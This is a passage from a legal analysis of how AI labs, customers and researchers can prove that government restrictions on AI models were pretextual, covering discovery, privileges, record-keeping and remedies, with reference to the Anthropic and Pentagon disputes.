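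The APA is of little use against such a request. The exemption for export controls might not apply, because officials did not use their export powers. But a request is unlikely to count as final agency action, because it does not change anyone's legal rights. If the request came from the President's close advisers, it may not have come from an agency.

A challenger would have to show that compliance was not "voluntary" in practice. Kessler's remark about his bureau's tools helps, since he was describing what could happen to labs that do not follow the process in the executive order. But he made it in July, so it does not show what officials told OpenAI in June. A lab would need something as direct as Hegseth's post to contractors, such as an email from an official telling it to delay a launch or face a licence requirement the next day. Even then, the government could argue that it had only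 warned of a decision it had not yet made.

### When pressure becomes coercion

The First Amendment offers another route to court review because it does not require final agency action. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a distributor lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people. It could not ban them, but it mentioned possible prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped selling the books. Four publishers sued, and the Supreme Court held that the commission was running an unlawful system of informal censorship. The publishers could sue even though the commission had written only to the distributor.

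The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The association alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten punishment to suppress speech they dislike. Courts consider the official's tone and legal powers, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

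Some of this fits the GPT-5.6 release. Two weeks earlier, Commerce had taken a rival's models offline in an evening, and OpenAI almost certainly knew that. A polite request from officials with such powers may feel like an order. But the officials may simply have persuaded OpenAI, which has its own reasons not to release a model that helps criminals break into computers.

Both cases also concern speech that officials wanted to suppress, whereas a request to delay a model because of its hacking abilities is not obviously aimed at anyone's views. *Vullo* would fit much better if an official told a lab that its next launch would go smoothly once its chief executive stopped criticising the President. The official's security reason would then be a pretext for suppressing speech, and the lab could prove that without showing that the government issued a formal order.

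*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) is another obstacle for customers. Two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek an order against the officials. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts and had begun doing so before much of the pressure, and the plaintiffs could not link particular removals to particular officials.

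The government could say the same about a business that wanted GPT-5.6 and was not on the list. OpenAI has staged some of its releases since 2019, RUSI notes, and it already offered selected users a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5. The business would have a good reply, that OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request. But it would still have to persuade a judge that OpenAI would give it access if officials withdrew that request. OpenAI could prove its own injury more easily, but RUSI points out that being a trusted partner of the government may be worth more to a lab than staying independent.

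## What evidence outside the official record can a challenger obtain?

A challenger who suspects pretext usually needs facts that only officials know, such as when Commerce's testers finished their work on Fable 5 or what officials told OpenAI before it held back GPT-5.6. An APA lawsuit is a poor way to get these facts because the judge normally reads only the administrative record, and the agency accused of hiding its reasons compiles that record.

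The APA requires courts to review "the whole record" but does not define the phrase (Gavoor and Platt 2020). The government reads it narrowly. At a July 2018 hearing in the census case, a government lawyer said the record contains the decision and the information behind it, but not the discussions that led to it (transcript submitted to the Supreme Court by Solicitor General Noel Francisco, *In re United States Department of Commerce*, 2018). On that reading, even an honest agency will leave out the emails in which officials chose their reason. Judge Jesse Furman asked how Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could have begun discussing the citizenship question soon after taking office when the record held "virtually nothing" from before the Justice Department's December 2017 letter.

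One reason to keep the record narrow is that staff may give franker advice if they don't expect the other side's lawyers to read it. Another is that a judge is supposed to check the agency's work, not hold a trial about it. Francisco also argued that an official's state of mind is generally irrelevant to whether a decision is lawful.

### Completing the record

A challenger can most easily obtain documents that the agency considered but left out of the record. Those documents belonged in the record from the start, so requesting them is not really an exception to the record rule. But courts presume that the agency compiled its record properly, so the challenger must show that the missing material exists and that the decision-makers considered it. For example, if an agency's order restricting a model mentions two rounds of tests, but the agency files the results of only the second, the lab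 can use the order to prove that the first results are missing.

The census plaintiffs had evidence nearly as good in Ross's own conflicting statements. Ross wrote in his decision memo that he "set out to take a hard look" at adding a citizenship question after the Justice Department asked for it, and he told a House committee under oath that the department had "initiated the request". In a half-page memo of 21 June 2018, he then disclosed that he had been considering the question months before that request. On 3 July, Furman ordered the government to complete the record and to produce a privilege log listing each document it was withholding and the legal ground for doing so.

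Without a privilege log, a challenger may not know which documents to ask for. In the census case, the government's lawyer said that most courts do not require a log in APA cases because internal discussions are not part of the record. Judge Furman ordered one, relying on an unpublished appeals court order from litigation over DACA. He added that the argument for a log was stronger in the census case because it did not involve immigration or national security. An agency defending an AI restriction would say that its case does involve national security.

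The agency would also cite a 2017 Supreme Court ruling in another DACA case. The justices held that the trial judge should have decided the government's threshold arguments before ordering it to complete the record. Furman went ahead before ruling on such arguments because both sides had already fully argued them in the states' lawsuit and the census deadline was close. A lab should expect to argue about whether the court can hear its case before it argues about missing documents.

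The government agreed to add the 12,000 pages that were so damaging to Ross. The Supreme Court noted that the government had not contested Furman's finding that the record was incomplete, so the justices did not have to decide whether an agency that objects must include its internal deliberations. Government lawyers are unlikely to agree to such an addition again.

### Declarations that explain the technology

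Judges can also accept outside evidence that helps them understand a technical subject. The record the Pentagon first compiled on Anthropic contained no explanation of how Claude runs on military systems. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, described how Claude runs on those systems and how the Pentagon tests new models in a declaration, a signed statement for the court.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the declaration as background to the APA claim. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, Judge Lin could use it to understand the technology and check the integrity of the Pentagon's analysis, but not to decide whether the designation was correct or wise. The permitted and forbidden uses can be hard to separate. Ramasamy's statement that Anthropic cannot reach installed models, for example, both explains how the technology works and shows that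 the Pentagon's main claim was wrong. But the Pentagon was badly placed to object, because its lawyers had themselves relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing and had added to the record two declarations that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote for the lawsuit.

The lawyers also argued that Anthropic should have sent the declaration to the Pentagon instead of filing it in court. This is normally a good argument, because an agency can't consider evidence it never received. Judge Lin rejected the argument because Anthropic did not learn the basis for the designation until after it sued.

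Courts are less likely to accept a declaration that disputes an agency's predictions. At the census hearing, the government argued that judges may not use outside experts to attack an agency's expert analysis. An engineer can probably explain to a court what a safety filter does, but the government can much more easily exclude the engineer's opinion that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Proof of bad faith

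A challenger who wants emails or testimony about motive usually needs the bad-faith exception. Under the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, judges may require officials to testify about their decisions after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Every federal appeals court recognises this exception, according to the National Law Review's *Going Beyond*, but the great majority of courts have declined to use it.

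Furman used it on 3 July 2018, at the same hearing where he ordered the government to complete the record. Courthouse News reported that he let the states seek ten depositions, or sworn interviews, of Commerce and Justice Department officials. As evidence of bad faith he cited, among other things, that Ross had favored the question early on, asked the Justice Department for help and overruled the Census Bureau's staff.

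In a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Department of Commerce* (2018), Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, saw nothing unusual in any of this for a new Cabinet secretary. He wrote that such a serious accusation against another branch "requires an extraordinary justification", and he would have paused all discovery outside the record while the Court considered the matter.

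In 2019 the Supreme Court majority held that on 3 July Furman should only have ordered the government to complete the record. It still considered everything the plaintiffs had found through the wider discovery he ordered, but only because the documents the government then added were so damaging that they "largely justified" that discovery. A challenger should therefore ask for missing documents first, and use them to argue for testimony.

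The Ninth Circuit states the exception a little more broadly. In *Lands Council v. Powell* (2005), it allowed outside evidence "when plaintiffs make a showing of agency bad faith", without requiring a strong showing. Judge Lin applied this rule to Michael's email of 4 March, in which he told Dario Amodei that the two sides were very close to a deal. She cited an earlier California decision that called pretext "the paradigm of agency bad faith".

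Anthropic already had this email because Michael had sent it to the company's chief executive, so it needed only the court's permission to use it, not discovery. Judge Lin gave that permission after finding significant evidence of pretext in the record, which is close to the sequence the Supreme Court wanted in the census case.

She also wrote that neither the email nor Ramasamy's declaration was necessary to her conclusions, so her APA ruling could stand even if the Ninth Circuit decides she should have excluded them. Furman also found that the completed census record was enough by itself to prove pretext. A challenger facing an agency that has compiled a tidy record will depend much more on outside evidence and will find it harder to get.

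### Testimony from senior officials

Courts are most reluctant to let challengers question the head of an agency. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941). The challengers' lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he studied the record and consulted his staff before setting the rates that agents at livestock markets could charge. Justice Felix Frankfurter thought they should not have been allowed to. He compared the Secretary to a judge, whom nobody may question about how he reached a decision, and wrote that courts and agencies should respect each other's independence.

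Judges now order such testimony only in exceptional circumstances. In New York, a challenger can show that the official has unique first-hand knowledge, or that no less burdensome source has the necessary information. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered Ross's deposition on 21 September 2018 and limited it to four hours. Furman relied on several gaps that only Ross seemed able to fill:

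- Ross's three closest advisers had repeatedly testified that he alone could answer certain questions.
- No witness could name the "other senior Administration officials" who, by Ross's account, had first raised the idea.
- Ross had told Congress that he was not aware of any White House discussions with him or his team about the question. There was now reason to believe that he had consulted Steve Bannon, then a senior White House adviser.

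The government's lawyers had also weakened their own position. To withhold documents written by Ross's staff, they argued that only the final decision-maker's reasons mattered. To avoid a deposition of John Gore, the acting head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, they argued that only Commerce's intent mattered. Furman pointed out that both arguments made Ross the central witness.

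Francisco replied that there is nothing exceptional about a Cabinet secretary being personally involved in an important decision. He noted that the government had offered written answers or a witness to speak for the department. Furman thought neither would let the plaintiffs test Ross's credibility.

The Supreme Court put Ross's deposition on hold in October but let the other discovery continue. That included the deposition of Gore, who agreed that the Justice Department did not need the question to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The plaintiffs then won at trial without deposing Ross, and Furman withdrew the deposition order as moot, so the justices never decided whether the order was proper.

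This outcome supports Francisco's view that Ross's testimony was not essential. The officials who drafted the order or ran the tests are easier to depose than Hegseth or Lutnick and may know more about how the written reasons came about, so a lab would probably do better to seek their testimony.

### Wider discovery for constitutional claims

Constitutional claims can avoid many of these obstacles, because courts can consider evidence outside the administrative record when deciding them. The census plaintiffs also alleged racial discrimination, a claim that required Furman to examine all the available evidence of Ross's intent. They eventually lost that claim, but it gave Furman a second reason to order the deposition.

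Anthropic's retaliation claim let the company use its own witnesses. Sarah Heck, its head of policy, attended the 24 February meeting at which Hegseth gave his ultimatum, and she described the meeting in a declaration. The government did not dispute her account. Judge Lin might have known much less about the meeting if she had been limited to the Pentagon's file.

The government can fairly object that a challenger should not escape the record rule by giving an APA claim a constitutional label. According to a decision that Judge Lin cited, courts in the western states typically allow discovery on constitutional claims when those claims differ meaningfully from the APA claims in the same lawsuit. A lab that says an agency ignored its test results is making an APA argument, whatever it calls the claim. But if the lab says that officials punished it for a newspaper interview, it raises a separate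 question that may require evidence outside the agency's file.

### Privileged and classified evidence

Even when a judge allows discovery, the government can invoke **deliberative-process privilege** to withhold advice, recommendations and discussion that came before a decision. These are often the documents that would reveal a pretext. A judge can still order disclosure if the challenger's need is great enough. In 1998 the D.C. Circuit held that the privilege does not apply when a claim depends on the government's intent, as a discrimination claim does. A lab could argue that the same exception covers a retaliation claim.

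The **state secrets privilege** is much stronger. The head of a department can claim it for information whose disclosure would endanger national security. If the judge agrees, neither side can use that evidence, however badly the challenger needs it, and sometimes the case cannot continue without it.

The government can also show **classified evidence to the judge alone**. It can then win because of a document that the challenger has never seen. Congress provided for this in the 2018 supply-chain law, which governs lawsuits over § 4713 designations. The U.S. Code's *Title 41* sets out the procedure in § 1327:

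- The supplier has 60 days after notice to petition the D.C. Circuit.
- The government files a record of the information that the official "relied upon".
- The supplier receives the unclassified part, except for privileged or otherwise protected material.
- Only the judges see the rest, including classified documents and information from foreign intelligence surveillance. They may never release it to the supplier.
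- The judges may uphold the decision on the strength of the classified information.

These rules make pretext harder to prove in two ways. First, the government could argue that the record excludes documents officials considered but did not rely on, such as a reassuring test report that the Secretary read and rejected. Second, the law sends even constitutional claims about the designation to the D.C. Circuit, and appeals courts do not ordinarily supervise depositions and document requests. A lab therefore cannot easily use a retaliation claim to get discovery about a § 4713 designation. Anthropic's declarations in California concerned the other designation, under § 3252.

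The supplier may also learn little before it sues. Under § 4713, the agency describes the basis for its recommendation only as far as national security and law enforcement allow, and it can classify its written decision.

A similar rule applies to export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information sharing for purposes of judicial review* (2020) lets the Commerce Department give classified information privately to a court that is reviewing an export-control action. If Legion had continued its lawsuit over Fable 5, the department might have shown the judge its evidence about the model's safeguards without showing Legion.

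Secrecy is easy to justify when the evidence explains how to get past a model's safeguards, since publishing it would help others do so. But a judge who reviews the evidence without the challenger's lawyers may miss a technical mistake. WuXi's lawyers could show that the Pentagon had confused a share of a fund with a share of the company because they could compare the Pentagon's report with its sources. A judge who saw only the report might have accepted the figure. In cases outside § 1327, a judge can reduce this risk by asking for an unclassified summary or by letting lawyers with security clearances see the evidence.

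### Sources outside the lawsuit

Anyone can request federal documents under the Freedom of Information Act without first proving an injury or bad faith. The advocacy group Protect Democracy did so in August 2026, after the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release. According to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the request covered the framework, the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it. On 1 September the group sued two White House offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury to enforce the request, and sought a preliminary injunction.

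The group argues that officials now choose which companies can release models and which customers can use them. The documents could test that claim. A rule that lets officials veto a customer would help a lab show that its compliance was not really voluntary, while a simple timetable for sharing models would support the government.

The act exempts classified information and privileged internal discussions, so an agency can often withhold the emails that would best show its motive. Requests can also take longer than a short restriction lasts. To use a document obtained this way in an APA case, a lab has to show that the agency considered it or that the bad-faith exception applies, though the document may itself prove that the record is incomplete.

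Testimony to Congress is public and usually quicker to obtain. When Furman ordered the government to complete the record, he considered Ross's testimony to the House because it conflicted with Ross's later memo. Jeffrey Kessler testified that the Fable 5 order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and a challenger could likewise compare that testimony with the dates on the testers' files.

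An agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, can examine the agency's files and interview its staff without making a strong showing of bad faith to a judge. But the inspector general may report too late to help a challenger. The Commerce Department's inspector general reported on Ross's testimony two years after the Supreme Court decided the census case.

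## What record should labs and other challengers build?

A lab may never see officials' emails, but it controls its own files and what it sends to the agency. A document that reaches officials before they decide can become part of the administrative record, while one that the lab writes later for its lawsuit usually has to qualify as extra-record evidence.

### Before any restriction

| What to keep | What it helps to prove |
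|---|---|
| Dated test results for each model version | The agency ignored evidence or relied on the wrong version (APA) |
| Evaluations by outside testers | The same, and the agency cannot dismiss them as the lab's own work |
| A description of each safeguard and its known limits | The agency overlooked a narrower measure or misunderstood the technology (APA) |
| Notes of government briefings, with dates, names and questions | What officials knew, and whether they raised the concern they later cited (APA and retaliation) |
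| Approvals, clearances and contracts | The agency changed its view of the facts, and customers relied on the old one (APA) |

Government approvals helped Anthropic in the Northern District of California. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, gave Claude the highest cloud security certification for unclassified work. Judge Lin took this and Anthropic's security clearance as a sign that the Pentagon had not regarded Anthropic's limits on Claude's use as a security risk. But a lab should note what each approval covered, because a cloud security certification is poor evidence of whether a model will refuse a lawful order, which was the D.C. Circuit's main concern.

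Ordinary emails can matter too. President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon. They could have meant hard bargaining, which would help the government, or public pressure, which would help Anthropic's retaliation claim. Judge Lin concluded that they meant public pressure, partly because the private negotiations had been so courteous. In one email, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic made its proposals with "tremendous respect and deference" for the Pentagon's expertise. A few angry emails from him would have supported the hard-bargaining reading.

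Lawfare reports that at the July hearing, the government said it feared undisclosed guardrails Anthropic had built into its products. A lab can weaken that argument by giving the agency a dated list of what it has trained each version to refuse. The list also proves that the model can refuse, so the lab should include test results showing how often the model refuses the tasks the agency needs.

### In the first days of a restriction

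When Commerce restricted Fable 5 in June, much of the discussion took place by phone. A source familiar with the calls said Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic said the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

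A lab can avoid much of this confusion by emailing the official a summary of what each side said on the same day as each call. A judge may trust that email over an official's memory months later, although an official's failure to reply would not prove the lab's version of the call. The lab should also ask in writing for the statute, the agency's finding and the unclassified evidence. This request supports a due process claim by showing that the lab wanted to respond and when it asked. It also makes a post hoc rationalization easier to spot, since the agency either gives its reason at the time or leaves a dated request unanswered.

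The lab should send its technical rebuttal to the agency as well as the court, and ask officials to add it to the file. If the rebuttal arrives before the decision, it supports an APA argument that the agency ignored an important issue. If it arrives afterwards, the lab should ask the agency to reconsider, because a refusal may give the court a second decision to review on a fuller file.

However, replying can weaken a claim that notice came too late. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, 16 days after the designation. Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that any failure to give earlier notice was harmless because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge".

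A lab should reply even if the agency hears it only after removing the model, because otherwise the agency's factual claims would go unanswered. But the lab should also explain what an earlier hearing would have changed. It could, for example, name customers who left in the meantime or describe a fix that the agency could have tested before removing the model.

**An offer of narrower measures** matters under both supply-chain statutes because the Secretary must first rule out less intrusive ones. It also helps in arbitrary-and-capricious review and in free speech cases where the breadth of a restriction matters. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude, which would have been slow and costly. An offer that the agency can adopt at once is harder to reject for those reasons. For example, a lab could write,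 "By 6 p.m. tomorrow we can block requests about hospital networks for all customers, and your testers can check the block with the attached 200 prompts." A general statement such as "We are happy to discuss options" is nearly useless.

### The rationale log

From the first day, somebody at the lab should keep a log of every reason that officials give. Suppose an agency restricts a lab's Model A on 4 May. The log might look like this:

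| Date | Speaker and source | Reason given | Legal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May | Head of the agency's testing office, by phone, confirmed by email | Model A helps users attack hospital networks | Shows that the concern came before the order, which helps the agency |
| 4 May | Agency head, signed order | "Unacceptable misuse risk" | The reason a court will review under the APA |
| 6 May | Agency head, on television | The lab's chief executive "should have kept quiet" | Strong evidence of retaliation |
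| 9 May | White House adviser, on social media | The lab is unpatriotic | Weak, unless the adviser influenced the order |
| 20 June | Agency's lawyers, in a brief | The lab reports incidents too slowly | Probably a post hoc rationalization |

FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) used dated statements in this way in the California case. The free speech group and its allies cited social media posts by Hegseth and Under Secretary Emil Michael, and the memo in which Michael called Anthropic's public statements "duplicitous" and said they were about "brand-building".

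The log should include the full text of each statement, because the D.C. Circuit majority found support for the government in other sentences of Hegseth's post. It should also include entries that help the agency, such as the 3 May call. The agency's lawyers will find them, and a lab that knows about them early can better judge whether to sue.

### After the restriction takes effect

**Declarations on harm** help prove standing and the need for a quick court order. In a retaliation claim, they also help show that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. Anthropic's witnesses said over 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about dealing with it. They said one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated it would lose 50% to 100% of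 its revenue from Pentagon-related customers if the measures stood.

The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown between April and June. Judge Lin gave that growth little weight because she had blocked the measures in March. The D.C. Circuit had found the company's losses less persuasive when it refused to suspend the other designation. A lab should therefore record its losses customer by customer before any court intervenes, and exclude customers who left over price.

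A challenger should also save **each agency's own order** to prove final agency action. On one APA claim, Judge Lin ruled against Anthropic on five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department. They had taken steps to comply with Trump's order, but the record did not show that they had finished deciding. A notice saying "access suspended until further guidance" may not be enough, but a message permanently ending a contract probably is.

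**Evidence that the government still uses the model** helps show that officials did not believe their stated reason. This evidence is weaker during a phase-out, because an agency that depends on a model may need time to replace it even if the danger is real. The Pentagon, for example, gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude. A new deployment after the ban is much stronger evidence. The lab may know little about how the government uses its model, as Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. But it can keep invoices and requests for new accounts, and ask the agency in writing what precautions it has taken.

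### Five models, one restriction

**Comparisons with rival models** can support a claim of unequal treatment under the APA and help prove motive in a retaliation claim. Suppose an independent tester gives Model A and four rivals the same 200 requests for help attacking hospital networks. The tester runs the requests once with the models' filters off and once on the public versions, then sends all the results to the agency on 10 April. On 4 May the agency restricts only Model A.

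| Model | Harmful answers, filters off | Harmful answers, public version | Users | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (restricted) | 30 (15%) | 12 (6%) | 20 million | March |
| B | 31 (15.5%) | 13 (6.5%) | 300,000 | February |
| C | 29 (14.5%) | 2 (1%) | 18 million | January |
| D | 33 (16.5%) | 14 (7%) | 25 million | January |
| E | 6 (3%) | 1 (0.5%) | 9 million | February |

With filters off, Models B, C and D did about as badly as Model A. The small gaps between the four could easily be due to chance, because a score of 15% on 200 requests has a margin of error of about five percentage points. So the score alone cannot explain why the agency restricted only Model A.

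But this is weak evidence of a bad motive. Officials picking one of the four models at random would choose Model A 25% of the time. Suppose a judge initially sees a 10% chance that officials wanted to punish Model A's lab, and assumes that if they did, they would certainly have picked Model A. The comparison should raise that figure to only about 31% (0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25)). Judges don't calculate like this, but the calculation shows why the lab needs to rule out innocent explanations.

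- **Weaker safeguards.** The public version of Model C gave only two harmful answers, so its filters work much better than Model A's. The agency had a good reason to leave it alone.
- **Reach.** Model B is as risky as Model A per request, but it has 300,000 users instead of 20 million. The agency could reasonably start with the larger danger.
- **Order of release.** Model D has more users than Model A and slightly worse results, and it came out two months earlier. The agency might still be working through the models one at a time. Its review schedule would help to settle this, as would proof that it had not contacted Model D's lab six months later.

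Only Model D is a close match, but one close match that the agency knew about helps the lab more than three loose ones. The delivery on 10 April shows that the agency had Model D's results when it acted, which the lab needs for its APA claim after *DJI*.

Two other explanations could remain. Model D's lab may have promised a fix, or the agency may have received a report of a real attack that used Model A. Model A's lab should ask the agency about both in writing. If the answer to both is no, and it was the only lab to criticise the agency, the government would struggle to meet the same-decision test.

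The comparison does not show that Model A is safe. The agency could respond by restricting Model D too, which would end the unequal treatment without helping Model A's lab.

### When a lab's own words defeat it

Labs often publish **system cards**, which describe a model's tests and dangers. The government can quote these and other company statements as evidence of risk. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote "As Anthropic admits" before saying that Claude can refuse tasks. It also relied on executives' descriptions of training that Anthropic regards as a safety feature.

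Anthropic's descriptions of its mission also hurt its retaliation claim. In a passage that Reason reproduces, the majority quoted the company's statement that its limits reflected "the very purpose" for which its founders created it, and treated the statement as a sign that the Pentagon had long tolerated such speech. A lab claiming retaliation should identify the statement that angered officials and show what changed afterward.

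A lab should disclose its model's dangers even if doing so could weaken a future lawsuit, because users need the warning and concealment would give the agency a good reason to distrust the company. But the lab can word its warnings precisely. An agency could easily quote "Model A can help attack hospitals" to justify a restriction. "With its filters on, Model A gave harmful answers to 6% of 200 test requests" is just as honest, and it gives a judge a figure to compare with other models.

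**Calls for regulation** can cause similar trouble. Defenders of the June order argued that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon and asked the government to regulate it. Such statements cannot give an agency powers that Congress has withheld, but they make it harder to argue that the agency's fear is so far-fetched that it must be a pretext. A lab that wants the government to be able to block unsafe models should also say what protections it expects, such as published standards and a chance to respond, so that it can object consistently if officials skip them.

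**Leaked memos** may also reach the court. On 27 February, after the Pentagon said it would cut ties, Amodei reportedly wrote to staff calling OpenAI's safety arrangements with the Pentagon "safety theater" and much of the two organisations' messaging "straight up lies". Michael later cited the leaked text in a declaration. Judge Lin noted that the article containing it was dated 4 March, the day after the designation, and that nothing suggested the Pentagon had seen the memo earlier. So the memo could not explain why Hegseth had acted. It might have mattered more if it had leaked two days earlier, or if the Pentagon had issued a new designation that relied on it.

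**A refusal to fix a reported flaw** would probably hurt a challenger's case most. If David Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to repair Fable 5 or withdraw it, the government has a good answer on almost every issue, because it gave a warning, tried a milder measure first, and acted for a reason unrelated to Anthropic's speech.

Even if a lab believes a reported flaw is trivial, it should reply in writing that it has reproduced the flaw, explain why it considers the risk small, and say what it will fix and by when. If the two sides disagree about the danger, the lab can offer to let an outside tester decide.

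### Customers, foreign staff, researchers and trade groups

**Customers** can show standing with a contract, the date they lost access, the cost of replacing the model, and a letter from the lab promising to restore service if a court lifts the restriction. Because they rarely know much about officials' motives, they are better placed to prove that they relied on an earlier approval or that a narrower measure would have protected them.

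Military contractors need more detailed records. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) explains that a § 4713 restriction covers anything a contractor uses to perform the affected contract. A software company should therefore record which products contain the restricted model and which ones its engineers merely used the model to write. With those records, it can calculate the cost of compliance and show a judge where the order is unclear.

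**Foreign staff** suffered an especially direct injury in June because the order targeted them. An engineer could prove it with immigration documents, a job description and a record of the work that stopped. Staff in the US can usually bring constitutional claims, but the Supreme Court has said that foreigners abroad generally cannot. Managers can describe the effect on the rest of the team. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that a blunt restriction could "slow patching" and "fracture teams".

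Employers may not know which users an order like this covers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises labs and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might have let Anthropic cut off fewer people. They would also have narrowed the group that could sue, since US citizens who kept their access would have had no injury.

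**Researchers** need a specific project, because a general interest in testing the model for safety probably isn't enough for standing. A signed access agreement, a dated research plan and a list of the experiments the restriction stopped would make a much better case. Researchers whom the lab let in as a favour are in a weaker position than those with a contract, because the lab might not readmit them if the restriction were lifted.

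Researchers who don't sue can also help a lab by running the same tests on the restricted model and its rivals. In June more than 100 technology and cybersecurity executives wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that the government had acted "without any real risk to justify it". The letter shows how widespread the opposition is, but it would be stronger evidence about risk if it included such test results.

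**Trade groups** can sue on behalf of their members if at least one member could have sued alone, the case fits the group's purpose, and the case doesn't require individual members to take part. The group should be ready to name an injured member, which can be difficult because companies often sue through a group so that officials won't know who is complaining.

In the Pentagon cases, trade groups filed supporting briefs instead, so they did not have to prove standing. TechNet and its allies described terminated contracts and the time their members had spent interpreting officials' "inconsistent and shifting" statements. Judge Lin quoted a similar brief when she found that the ban had frightened other contractors. But a brief is not sworn evidence, so a lab that needs to prove a lost contract should ask the customer for a declaration.

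### What an honest agency should write down

An agency that acts out of real concern can still lose in court if it keeps poor records. Before it restricts a model, it should write a memo stating who first raised the concern, including any political official, and which tests it relied on. The memo should also address the strongest evidence against the restriction, such as an earlier approval or the lab's rebuttal.

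The agency must also seriously consider alternatives in its written explanation, and Judge Lin found that Hegseth had not done so. Two or three sentences on each option might have been enough. If the agency plans to keep using the model for a while, it should explain why that is safe enough. The Pentagon said it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes, but its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any. An agency should record the result of such an audit even if it finds nothing.

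An official with the authority to impose the restriction has to sign it. Michael said that a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for assessing AI supply-chain risks, but Judge Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had not changed its regulation. The agency should also give the lab notice and consider its reply, or explain what would probably happen if it waited to do so.

An agency should not restrict access to a model because of criticism in the press. If criticism did influence the decision, deleting it from the memo would only hide the problem. The agency should instead give the matter to an official who was not involved in the quarrel and is free to reach a different result.

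For Model A, the core of an adequate memo could be quite short:

> On 10 April we received test results for five models. Model A gave harmful answers to 6% of requests with its filters on, and it has 20 million users. We considered blocking requests about hospital networks, but our testers got around the block in 31 of 100 attempts. Model D raises the same concern. Its developer has agreed to install a new filter by 1 June, and we will test it that week. On 2 May, Model A's developer declined to do the same. We will lift this restriction when Model A's rate of harmful answers falls below 1%.

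A dishonest agency could write the same paragraph, but it would need records of the 100 attempts, the agreement with Model D's developer, and the refusal of 2 May. Model A's lab would also have its own notes of what it said that day.

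## What does a finding of pretext achieve?

Anthropic won most of its claims in California, but the Pentagon still does not have to buy Claude. Judge Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March put the parties back where they had stood before the ban. It allowed the Pentagon to move to other suppliers, and agencies could still take any lawful step open to them on 27 February. A lab that proves pretext gets a particular restriction lifted, but does not get a customer or compensation for lost sales.

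### Cancelling the order or sending it back

The government asked Judge Lin to return the designation to the Pentagon so it could give better reasons, and to leave the designation in force meanwhile. The D.C. Circuit had done that for Hesai, the laser sensor maker. Judge Lin explained that Hesai had proved only a procedural error, which the Pentagon could correct by hearing from the company. Hegseth had no power to order contractors to boycott Anthropic, and further procedure would not give him that power. Judge Lin therefore chose vacatur.

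The judge contrasted the case with a 2012 environmental dispute, where the Ninth Circuit left a faulty decision standing because cancelling it would have been "economically disastrous" and could have caused regional blackouts. In this case, the government had been under her injunction for five months and could not name any harm the injunction had caused. She refused to delay the permanent injunction even for seven days.

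A finding of pretext might not end a restriction immediately if the model poses a real danger. Suppose emails prove that officials restricted a model to please a competitor, but the agency's tests also show that the model can open the valves at a water plant. A judge hearing an APA claim could reasonably leave the restriction in place for a few weeks while the agency makes a proper decision.

Vacatur cancels an agency's decision, so it could not cancel President Trump's order that every agency stop using Claude. Anthropic needed an injunction for that, which forbids officials from taking certain actions and which a court can enforce by holding them in contempt. The government objected that a court should not grant both remedies for the same harm. Judge Lin answered that vacatur alone would not stop agencies from carrying out Trump's order again. She directed the relief at the agencies because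 Trump was not a defendant.

### Who benefits after *Trump v. CASA*

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that universal injunctions, which protect everyone and not only the people who sued, probably exceed the powers Congress gave the federal courts. Trial judges had issued them to block an executive order on birthright citizenship. Judges may still give complete relief to the people who sued, even if others benefit incidentally, and class actions remain possible for larger groups.

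Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion expressly left open whether the APA allows courts to vacate agency action. Among scholars, John Harrison argues that the statute's instruction to "set aside" unlawful action does not authorise remedies for people outside the lawsuit, while Mila Sohoni argues that it lets courts cancel a rule for everyone.

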